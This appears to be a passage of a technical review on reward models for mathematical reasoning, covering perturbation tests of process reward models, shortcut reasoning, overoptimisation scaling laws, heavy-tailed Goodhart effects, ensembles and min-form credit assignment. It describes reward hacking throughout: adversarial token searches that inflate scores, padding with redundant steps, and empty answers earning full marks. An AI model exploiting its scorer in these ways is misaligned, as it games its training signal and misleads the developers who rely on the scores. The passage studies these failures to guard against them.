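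The experiments altered the question by removing it, swapping it for another problem's question, or replacing its numbers with random ones. They also altered the solution by deleting the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

With the smaller Skywork scorer and 32 solutions per question, removing the question changed individual scores least. Replacing it with a different question changed them more, and changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K. Among the alterations that only removed text, leaving just the final answer changed scores most. A scorer that could solve the problem itself would need only the question and that answer, so these scorers are probably grading the working without solving the problem.

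Xu and colleagues then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model generated the candidate solutions for the Skywork scorers, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated them for the others. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four of the collections.

| Scorer | Single answer | Best-of-N, unaltered | No question | Swapped question | First half cut | Second half cut |
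|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama 8B outcome, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 8B process, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

(Two published averages for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, 64.7 for swapped questions and 64.5 for the second cut, do not match the individual results. The figures above are recalculations.)

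The result that attracted attention is in the first row, where selection without the question was only 0.4 points less accurate than selection with it. Selection with the question had gained only 2.1 points over a single answer, so there was little gain to lose. On two of the four collections, accuracy was slightly higher without the question, which suggests that a difference of this size is mostly noise.

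The Llama scorers give clearer evidence because selection with them adds 8 to 10 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 and 1.9 points, about a quarter. For the outcome scorer, deleting the first half of the solution caused an equal loss. These results are hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the question matters little.

When the questions were swapped, the Llama scorers lost the whole benefit of selection and did slightly worse than a single answer. This result is even harder to reconcile with the claim that scorers ignore the question, because a scorer that did so would rank the candidates identically whichever question it received.

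### Whether a scorer needs the question

Solutions usually restate the problem. A typical solution to the problem about Jeff's walk begins with the fact that he walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back. Deleting the question therefore removes little information, but swapping it for another introduces a contradiction. This accounts for both results above without assuming that scorers neglect the question.

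Researchers had a similar argument over natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone did better than chance, so some suspected that ordinary models ignored the premise too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input used the context, even against strong cues in the rest of the text. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

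By the same reasoning, a scorer that does well without the question may still use it when it is provided. Changing the question is a better test of this, and in experiments by Xu and colleagues, the scores did change when the question changed.

Best-of-N has another weakness as a test of whether a reward model uses the question. If removing the question shifts the scores of all its answers equally, their ranking doesn't change and best-of-16 selects the same answer. The shift would also cancel in GRPO.

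The question's contribution to a score doesn't cancel when a developer compares answers to different questions, for example to choose training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied this case on open-ended requests with human helpfulness ratings, mainly using six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With the real prompts, the models' average scores for each prompt correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When one fixed instruction replaced all the prompts, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Part of the fall may come from the oddness of the substitute prompt. Still, a question can contribute a good deal to a score without affecting best-of-N.

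The most worrying case is a solution whose only fault is that it answers a different question. If Jeff's solution never mentioned the walk home and just multiplied 3 by 5, each line would be valid, and a scorer could find the mistake only by reading the question. Xu and colleagues average such solutions together with ones containing arithmetic errors, which a scorer can catch without the question. Their evidence supports only the claim that these scorers check whether a solution agrees with itself and with the question supplied, which is narrower than the claim in their title. Such checks are a large part of grading, but they don't establish that each step follows.

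### Eight alterations and two process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues built a broader set of tests, PRM-BiasBench, from a collection of mathematics solutions in which people had marked where the errors were. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions and checked them. People reviewed the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5, so they were less likely to catch mistakes in pairs with smaller score changes.

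The scorers were the 7-billion-parameter Skywork and Qwen models. The table shows the mean change in score for each alteration, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Alteration | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Terser steps | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
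| Question swapped | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Neither scorer reacted much to the first four alterations, which preserve the meaning. The scorers differed considerably on the other four, which Tiwari and colleagues class as damaging.

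Tiwari and colleagues report contradictory results for swapped questions. They write that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with most scores falling by around 0.8, while Qwen largely misses it. In their summary table, however, Qwen has the larger average drop. Skywork's mean change in the table is −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of solutions can have lost 0.8 or more. The labels may have been exchanged in one place, but the published figures don't establish which model detects a swapped question.

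The results for inserted assumptions also need careful interpretation. In one example, a solution about remainders gains a sentence assuming that two numbers are both greater than 20. If no later step uses the assumption, the solution still reaches the same answer. Skywork estimates the chance of eventual success, so a small drop in its score is partly defensible. Qwen is meant to find the first error, so its score should drop sharply, and it usually did. Qwen's scores tended either to collapse or to barely change, so a mean change of −0.78 would imply that roughly one corrupted solution in five kept its score.

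Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. The static results for Qwen suggest otherwise, because changing the numbers in the question lowered its score more than any other alteration, even though the solution stayed just as fluent. The conclusion fits Skywork better, since inserting a false assumption lowered its score by only 0.15.

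### When harmless changes do move the score

The near-zero averages for harmless edits also depend on the choice of edits. Shihab and colleagues tested five open process reward models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,687 mathematics solutions, many of them deliberately corrupted. They inserted whole redundant steps, reordered independent steps, or added confident words such as "clearly".

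Adding redundant steps raised the Qwen scorer's result by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. This is compatible with Tiwari and colleagues' test, in which wordiness seemed to have little or no effect on the score. They lengthened the existing steps and took the minimum step score, whereas adding steps can raise an average. The 10% threshold is also relative, so an increase from 0.05 to 0.056 counts.

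A stable average can hide a good deal of damage. When Shihab and colleagues reordered the steps, the average score from Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter scorer, rose by only 0.021. But the correlation between its scores and correctness fell from 0.381 to 0.229. They model the change as random noise unrelated to correctness or to the original score:

$$\rho' = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}}$$

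Here $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the correlations before and after, $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the original scores, and $\sigma_\eta$ is the spread of the noise. For the correlation to fall this far, the noise would need a spread about 1.3 times that of the original scores. Some of the fall may be justified, since annotators judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, and the filtering may not have caught every such case. Confident words lowered the correlation by at most 0.02 for any scorer.

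Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight held-out solutions, the best sequence raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer's result from 0.31 to 0.92, but the 7-billion-parameter version's only from 0.32 to 0.39. The longest sequence slightly lowered the Qwen scorer's result. Eight solutions is a very small sample, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such tokens exist.

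### Reasoning written to fit a known answer

A solution can also look sound because the policy already had the answer and wrote the steps to fit it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "shortcut reasoning". The term describes the policy's behaviour, which is separate from the shortcut features that a scorer may rely on.

To produce shortcut reasoning in mathematics, the researchers used GRPO to train policies with 3 to 4 billion parameters on problems where the correct answer also appeared as the question's index number. A response counted as shortcut reasoning if the policy answered correctly with this hint and incorrectly without it. For coding problems, they placed the solution at the start of the prompt.

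They then gave two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models equal numbers of four kinds of response: faithful and correct, faithful and wrong, shortcut and correct, and shortcut and wrong (from following a false hint). They counted a response as accepted if its score passed a threshold chosen to maximise accuracy. In mathematics, the share of accepted responses that were correct was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share that were faithful. In code, the gap was 7.15 points.

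This gap is weak evidence that reward models favour shortcut reasoning, which is what Zhang and colleagues infer from it. Its size depends heavily on how well the scorer judges correctness. A scorer that accepted responses at random from this balanced set would show no gap. One that judged correctness perfectly but ignored faithfulness would accept only correct responses, half of them faithful, and show a gap of 50 points. A gap of 9.4 points could therefore come from a mediocre judge of correctness that favours neither shortcut nor faithful reasoning.

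It is also unclear how much a scorer could detect from the text. If the written steps are valid, they do not show that the policy started from the answer. Other solutions contain errors that a scorer could catch by checking the steps. In one published example, from a variant with an openly stated hint, the policy treats 17/6 as approximately equal to 3/7 to reach the hinted answer of 60.

Zhang and colleagues find the hidden cases using the policy's own probabilities. They make the policy answer after each step and measure how concentrated its next-token predictions are. High concentration early on suggests that the policy settled on an answer before working through the problem. When this detector flags a response, they append a sentence warning that the response is probably inconsistent with the model's internal decision-making.

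The paper reports that the warning improved faithfulness among the accepted responses by 8.28% while accuracy held up. The plain sentence worked better than one giving a numerical probability, which the paper attributes to reward models making little use of such numbers. The improvement depends mostly on the detector, since the scorer only lowers the scores of responses that carry a warning. Because the experiment used fixed responses, it doesn't show whether a policy trained against these scores would learn to delay its commitment and escape the detector.

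### What a passed test is worth

A failed static test is informative however the developer intends to use the scorer. If redundant steps raise the score, a policy trained against the scorer may learn to add them. A pass is much less informative, because the test covers only the alterations that someone thought of, applied to solutions that no policy had yet optimised for that scorer.

The Qwen scorer did well on most of these tests but still gave full marks to the stock sentence that reinforcement learning produced. All eight alterations in PRM-BiasBench start from a full solution, so the benchmark does not test how a scorer rates an empty one.

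Averages can also hide rare faults that optimisation can find. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that earns it an undeserved 0.8 points. This raises the average score by only 0.0008, too little to notice in a table of mean changes. But at least one answer with the quirk appears in 1.6% of batches of 16 answers and 64% of batches of 1,024. In reinforcement learning, rewarding the quirk also makes it more likely to appear again.

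Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations are fixed in advance and that an adaptive opponent might find more. An easy improvement would be to repeat the static tests during training, on the policy's latest answers. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar with the smaller Skywork scorer. Rephrasing had barely affected the scores of ordinary solutions in the static tests, but it removed a large part of the trained policy's gain in score.

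## How optimising a score first raises and then lowers true quality

A scorer that is right on average can still mislead a developer who picks answers by score, because the highest-scoring answer is likely to be one that the scorer overrates. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the scorer adds a random error, unrelated to quality, with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 points above the average answer. About 1.25 points of this lead are true quality, and the rest is error.

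Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the share of the lead that reflects quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection but never reverse it. Choosing among 1,024 answers would still raise true quality by 2.3 points. Quality can fall only if the scorer is especially wrong about the answers it rates most highly. Suppose the quirk from the earlier example, present in one answer in 1,000, now always earns the top score, and answers with it are 2 points worse than average. Quality and error otherwise vary as above.

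| Answers sampled | Chance that a quirky answer wins | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.20 |
| 128 | 12% | 1.37 |
| 1,024 | 64% | −0.46 |

With few samples, the scorer mostly chooses among ordinary answers, where its scores are informative. With many samples, it mostly finds the quirk.

Gao and colleagues give an example of such a fault: a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers. Optimising against it can produce answers longer than any in the training data, at lengths where adding more no longer improves them.

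### The gold-judge experiments

Measuring this effect with human raters would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a gold judge, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and had the gold judge score the results. The prompts were general instructions, so the findings are about open-ended tasks.

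With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ gives the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ the strength of the later decline. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.)

For best-of-N, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The gain peaks at $d = 2$, where it is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of

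$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

so it reaches the peak near $N = 148$. The gain is gone at $d = 4$, or 16 nats.

However, the decline is slow in terms of samples. Best-of-16 already gets 90% of the peak gain in this example, and best-of-1,024 still has 95% of it. Reaching 16 nats would take about 24 million samples per question. A developer who uses best-of-N with a few dozen samples may therefore never see overoptimisation from a scorer with these coefficients. (The real coefficients depend on the scorer, and a worse one can peak much earlier.)

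Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL of 10 nats isn't comparable between the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

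Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, which also declined less. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Policies trained with different KL penalties had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

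### The same curve without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on ranked pairs, so it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall in true quality. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 was the gold judge, comparing each summary with one written by a person.

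As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then declined. With a loose constraint, the win rate often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot have caused the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, and its implicit reward depended more on length than the larger models' did. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

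Correcting for length did not remove the problem, and may have made it worse. The policy's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs was also a poor predictor of the quality of its summaries. The reasoning experiments found a similarly weak link between static tests and training results.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in true quality is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

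### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of training data. Three researchers at MIT have since proposed one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that a policy with a KL budget of $K$, informed by $M$ preference comparisons, can improve the average gold reward by at most

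$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In their model, the gold rewards of a large pool of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given question with probability $p$, so $p$ measures how much a comparison made for one question helps with another.

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under the optimised policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the starting policy. Setting $f$ to $t$ times a response's lead over the mean reward gives, for every positive $t$,

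$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This has the same square-root growth as the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve.

The data limit comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data provide no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a new question, and the policy cannot do better than the best of them. The largest of $m$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which leads to the term with $M$. Both steps hold however the developer trains the scorer, even with noisy labels.

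Extra data therefore raises the data limit only slightly. With $p = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 6001}$, or $4.17\sigma$. Three million comparisons would raise it to $4.69\sigma$, about 12% more. The KL budget that matches the data also grows slowly, from 8.7 to 11.0 nats. For best-of-N, however, even this small increase requires about 160,000 samples per question instead of about 16,000.

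Aouad and colleagues advise setting $K$ close to $\log(pM)$ because a larger budget risks overoptimisation, but their upper bound shows only that a larger budget stops helping, not that it lowers quality. They also construct a scorer that comes close to this bound by assigning each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising harder against that scorer would never lower average quality, so the decline must come from the ways in which real scorers fall short of it, including the shortcut features they learn.

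Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-3.3-Nemotron family as the gold judge. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$N$ reached at any $N$.

For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. In the noisy runs, 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones.

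A curve in plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (99.0% in the first case), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. This is expected because the two curves are almost linear functions of each other over the range from 600 to 300,000. The experiment is good evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weak evidence for the square root.

The study also added data in only one way, by covering more prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The fit therefore cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. About a third of the training prompts concerned coding and 8% concerned mathematics. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. Their second optimisation method reweighted the sampled answers to approximate the result of KL-penalised training.

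### What a KL budget controls

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for the true gain under a KL penalty that accounts for both the rise and the fall. Write $r$ for the proxy score, $r^*$ for the true reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. For the best policy under that penalty, the change in average true reward is

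$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

The second term is the weight that optimisation gives to each of the starting model's answers. Under a strong penalty, the weights rise gently with the score, so the gain depends on how well the score tracks quality across all answers. Under a weak penalty, almost all the weight goes to the few highest-scoring answers. If those answers are worse than average, the covariance is negative and true quality falls.

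Because the weights grow exponentially with the score, halving the penalty squares the factor by which an error inflates an answer's weight.

A developer with access to a gold judge can estimate this covariance from the starting model's answers before any training. In the experiments, fewer than 1,000 answers per question were usually enough. The estimate converges most slowly when the penalty is weak, which is also when overoptimisation is most likely.

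The formula describes an ideal policy, which training may not reach. On a summarisation task and a safety task, with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. But at the largest divergences, best-of-N needed nearly 10,000 samples per question.

A more basic weakness of a KL budget as a defence is that it measures distance from the starting model, while the scorer's reliability depends on distance from its training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) penalises the policy for leaving the region those data cover. With this penalty, the gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to overoptimise.

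A gentler form of best-of-N also exists, which picks an answer at random but gives higher-scoring answers better odds. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that with an imperfect scorer, the best strength of selection for a given $N$ lies between picking uniformly at random and always taking the top-scoring answer.

### When the errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors in the proxy reward are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with true quality no better than at the start.

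The trick is to produce extreme answers very rarely. Suppose a policy changes only 0.1% of its answers, replacing them with ones that the scorer overrates by more than 1,000 points. The average score rises by at least a point. If a share $q$ of the starting model's answers have such an error, and the policy raises that share to $a$, the KL divergence is about

$$a\log\frac{a}{q} - a$$

With a heavy tail of $1/t^2$, $q$ is one in a million and the KL divergence is 0.006 nats. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, $q$ is $e^{-1000}$ and the divergence is about 1 nat. As the answers used become rarer and more extreme, the heavy-tailed divergence approaches zero, while the light-tailed divergence stays near 1 nat.

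If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the error is independent of quality in practice. The empty answers that earned full marks from a process reward model support that doubt, since their lack of content made the error large.

Scores from two chat reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed. In a search for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly, the best one found beat the average by only 1.9 points. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore do not seem to explain the overoptimisation measured so far.

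Many scorers of reasoning return a number between 0 and 1, which limits the size of their errors but doesn't prevent harmful ones. For such bounded scores, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) examines how many answers score near the maximum and argues that this should determine how cautiously to select an answer.

Another remedy is to measure distance differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few very large ratios count for much more. In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 divergence is 0.69 nats, over 100 times the KL divergence, and it stays at 0.69 when the policy moves to rarer and more extreme answers.

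In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences designed to fool the scorer, this penalty kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. It is less clear whether it would help with an ordinary scorer, whose rewards appear to be light-tailed.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The example below applies each method to invented scores from five reward models.

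| Rule | Flawed answer, one scorer fooled (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Sound answer (1.5 from each) | Flawed answer, all fooled (4 from each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.60 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Lowest score | 1.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.88 | 1.50 | 4.00 |

When the five scores are averaged, a single scorer that overrates the flawed answer can rank it above the sound one. The two pessimistic rules prevent this, but no rule helps when all five scorers overrate the flawed answer.

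Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold judge, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

In the main best-of-N tests, which went up to 12,500 samples, the pessimistic rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. By the end of the run, ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than single scorers when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Part of that lead arose because the single scorers had already passed their peak, so stopping them earlier would have narrowed it.

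With PPO, the pessimistic rules slowed the decline in true quality but did not prevent it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single scorer needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and that penalty reduced performance considerably.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula,

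$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the scores that the ensemble considers plausible. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one the lowest score. Expanding the formula to its second term gives the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. For the flawed answer that fooled one scorer, $\beta = 1$ gives 1.21, which puts it safely below the sound one.

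Too much pessimism can also do harm. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a single reward model to be pessimistic. With that model, PPO worked better without a KL penalty, because the penalty excluded good policies. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models, more conservative training on fixed data can lead to more reward hacking when the policy later trains on its own answers. This happened even though an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models scored the answers.

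### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and made five reward models from each. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed once a policy had optimised against one of them.

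Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. On summarisation with best-of-N, the outputs they selected beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. Pretraining several models is expensive, so most developers would have to use ensembles that share a pretraining run.

Even the diverse ensembles shared errors. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, roughly 50% of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training on factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers, since a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the answers so far from the training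 data that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement does not show that their scores are reliable.

As gold judge, a large evaluator trained on the same preference data as the scorers detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, which had not seen those data. This is a concern for every experiment in which the gold judge also produced the training labels, because nobody has checked the gold judge for mistakes.

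Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a shared error costs. If each of $J$ scorers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Adding scorers shrinks the first part, while the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four scorers were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of scorers would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own noise is indistinguishable from an error that all the scorers share. Running one proof verifier several times is limited in the same way as adding scorers,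 since every run repeats the verifier's systematic mistakes.

Disagreement between the scorers cannot reveal an error they all share. If they all overrate an answer by one point, they give it the same scores they would give an answer that was one point better. Only outside evidence, such as a known correct answer, can distinguish the two cases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find the same limit in large ensembles. As an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that the average scorer would produce, which is ideal only if the scorers' errors average out to zero.

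Afrin and Shihab ran the most direct test on mathematics, using five scorers to choose among 32 answers to each GSM8K problem from a very weak model with 360 million parameters. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the single scorer that had looked best beforehand. The ensemble's advantage over the average single scorer was 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate rules, including using the lowest score and penalising variance, was clearly better than the mean. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble failed on most of the problems it could have got right.

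## What happens when a model is trained on step-by-step scores

Choosing among finished answers takes only one score per answer. Reinforcement learning with a process reward model also has to settle which steps deserve credit or blame for the result, a problem known as credit assignment. The usual approach credits each step with its own reward and all the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

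$G_t$ is the return of step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) makes distant rewards count for less. Adding up rewards makes sense in a game where every point counts towards the total, but it suits mathematics badly because one wrong step can ruin a solution however good the others are.

The four steps of Jeff's wrong solution scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85. With $\gamma = 1$, the first step has a return of 2.90, while the correct one-line solution gets 0.80. Adding three restatements that score 0.95 each raises the wrong solution's return to 5.75. Correcting the faulty third step could add at most 0.80, less than one restatement adds. A policy trained on these returns would therefore learn to write many easy steps.

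### The min-form rule

Cheng and colleagues argue that training should judge a solution as best-of-N selection often does, by its worst step. Their method, PURE, maximises the expected value of $\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$. If $w$ is the worst step, the steps before it share the blame because they led the policy there. The steps after it make no difference to the minimum. This gives the returns

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

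Existing training code adds up rewards, so the simplest way to get these returns is to change the rewards themselves. With $\gamma = 1$, each return is the step's own reward plus the next step's return, so the changed reward has to be $r^*_t = G_t - G_{t+1}$. That is $r_w$ at the worst step and zero everywhere else. PURE approximates it with a softmax, which gives low-scoring steps more weight:

$$r^*_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

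Lowering the temperature $T$ brings this closer to the true minimum. At $T = 0.1$, the setting used in training, Jeff's third step gets 99.7% of the weight and the whole solution scores 0.202. The three restatements now raise the score only to 0.203.

Cheng and colleagues work through a nine-step answer from training. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The scorer uses negative scores to mark steps as wrong. The last column below shows the results of the same formula at $T = 0.1$.

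| Step | Score | Sum-form return | Min-form return, T = 1 | Min-form return, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
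| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum-form returns make the planning steps more likely and every step of the solution less likely. Over many updates, this teaches the policy to plan and then stop. The example leaves out the baseline that training subtracts from each return.

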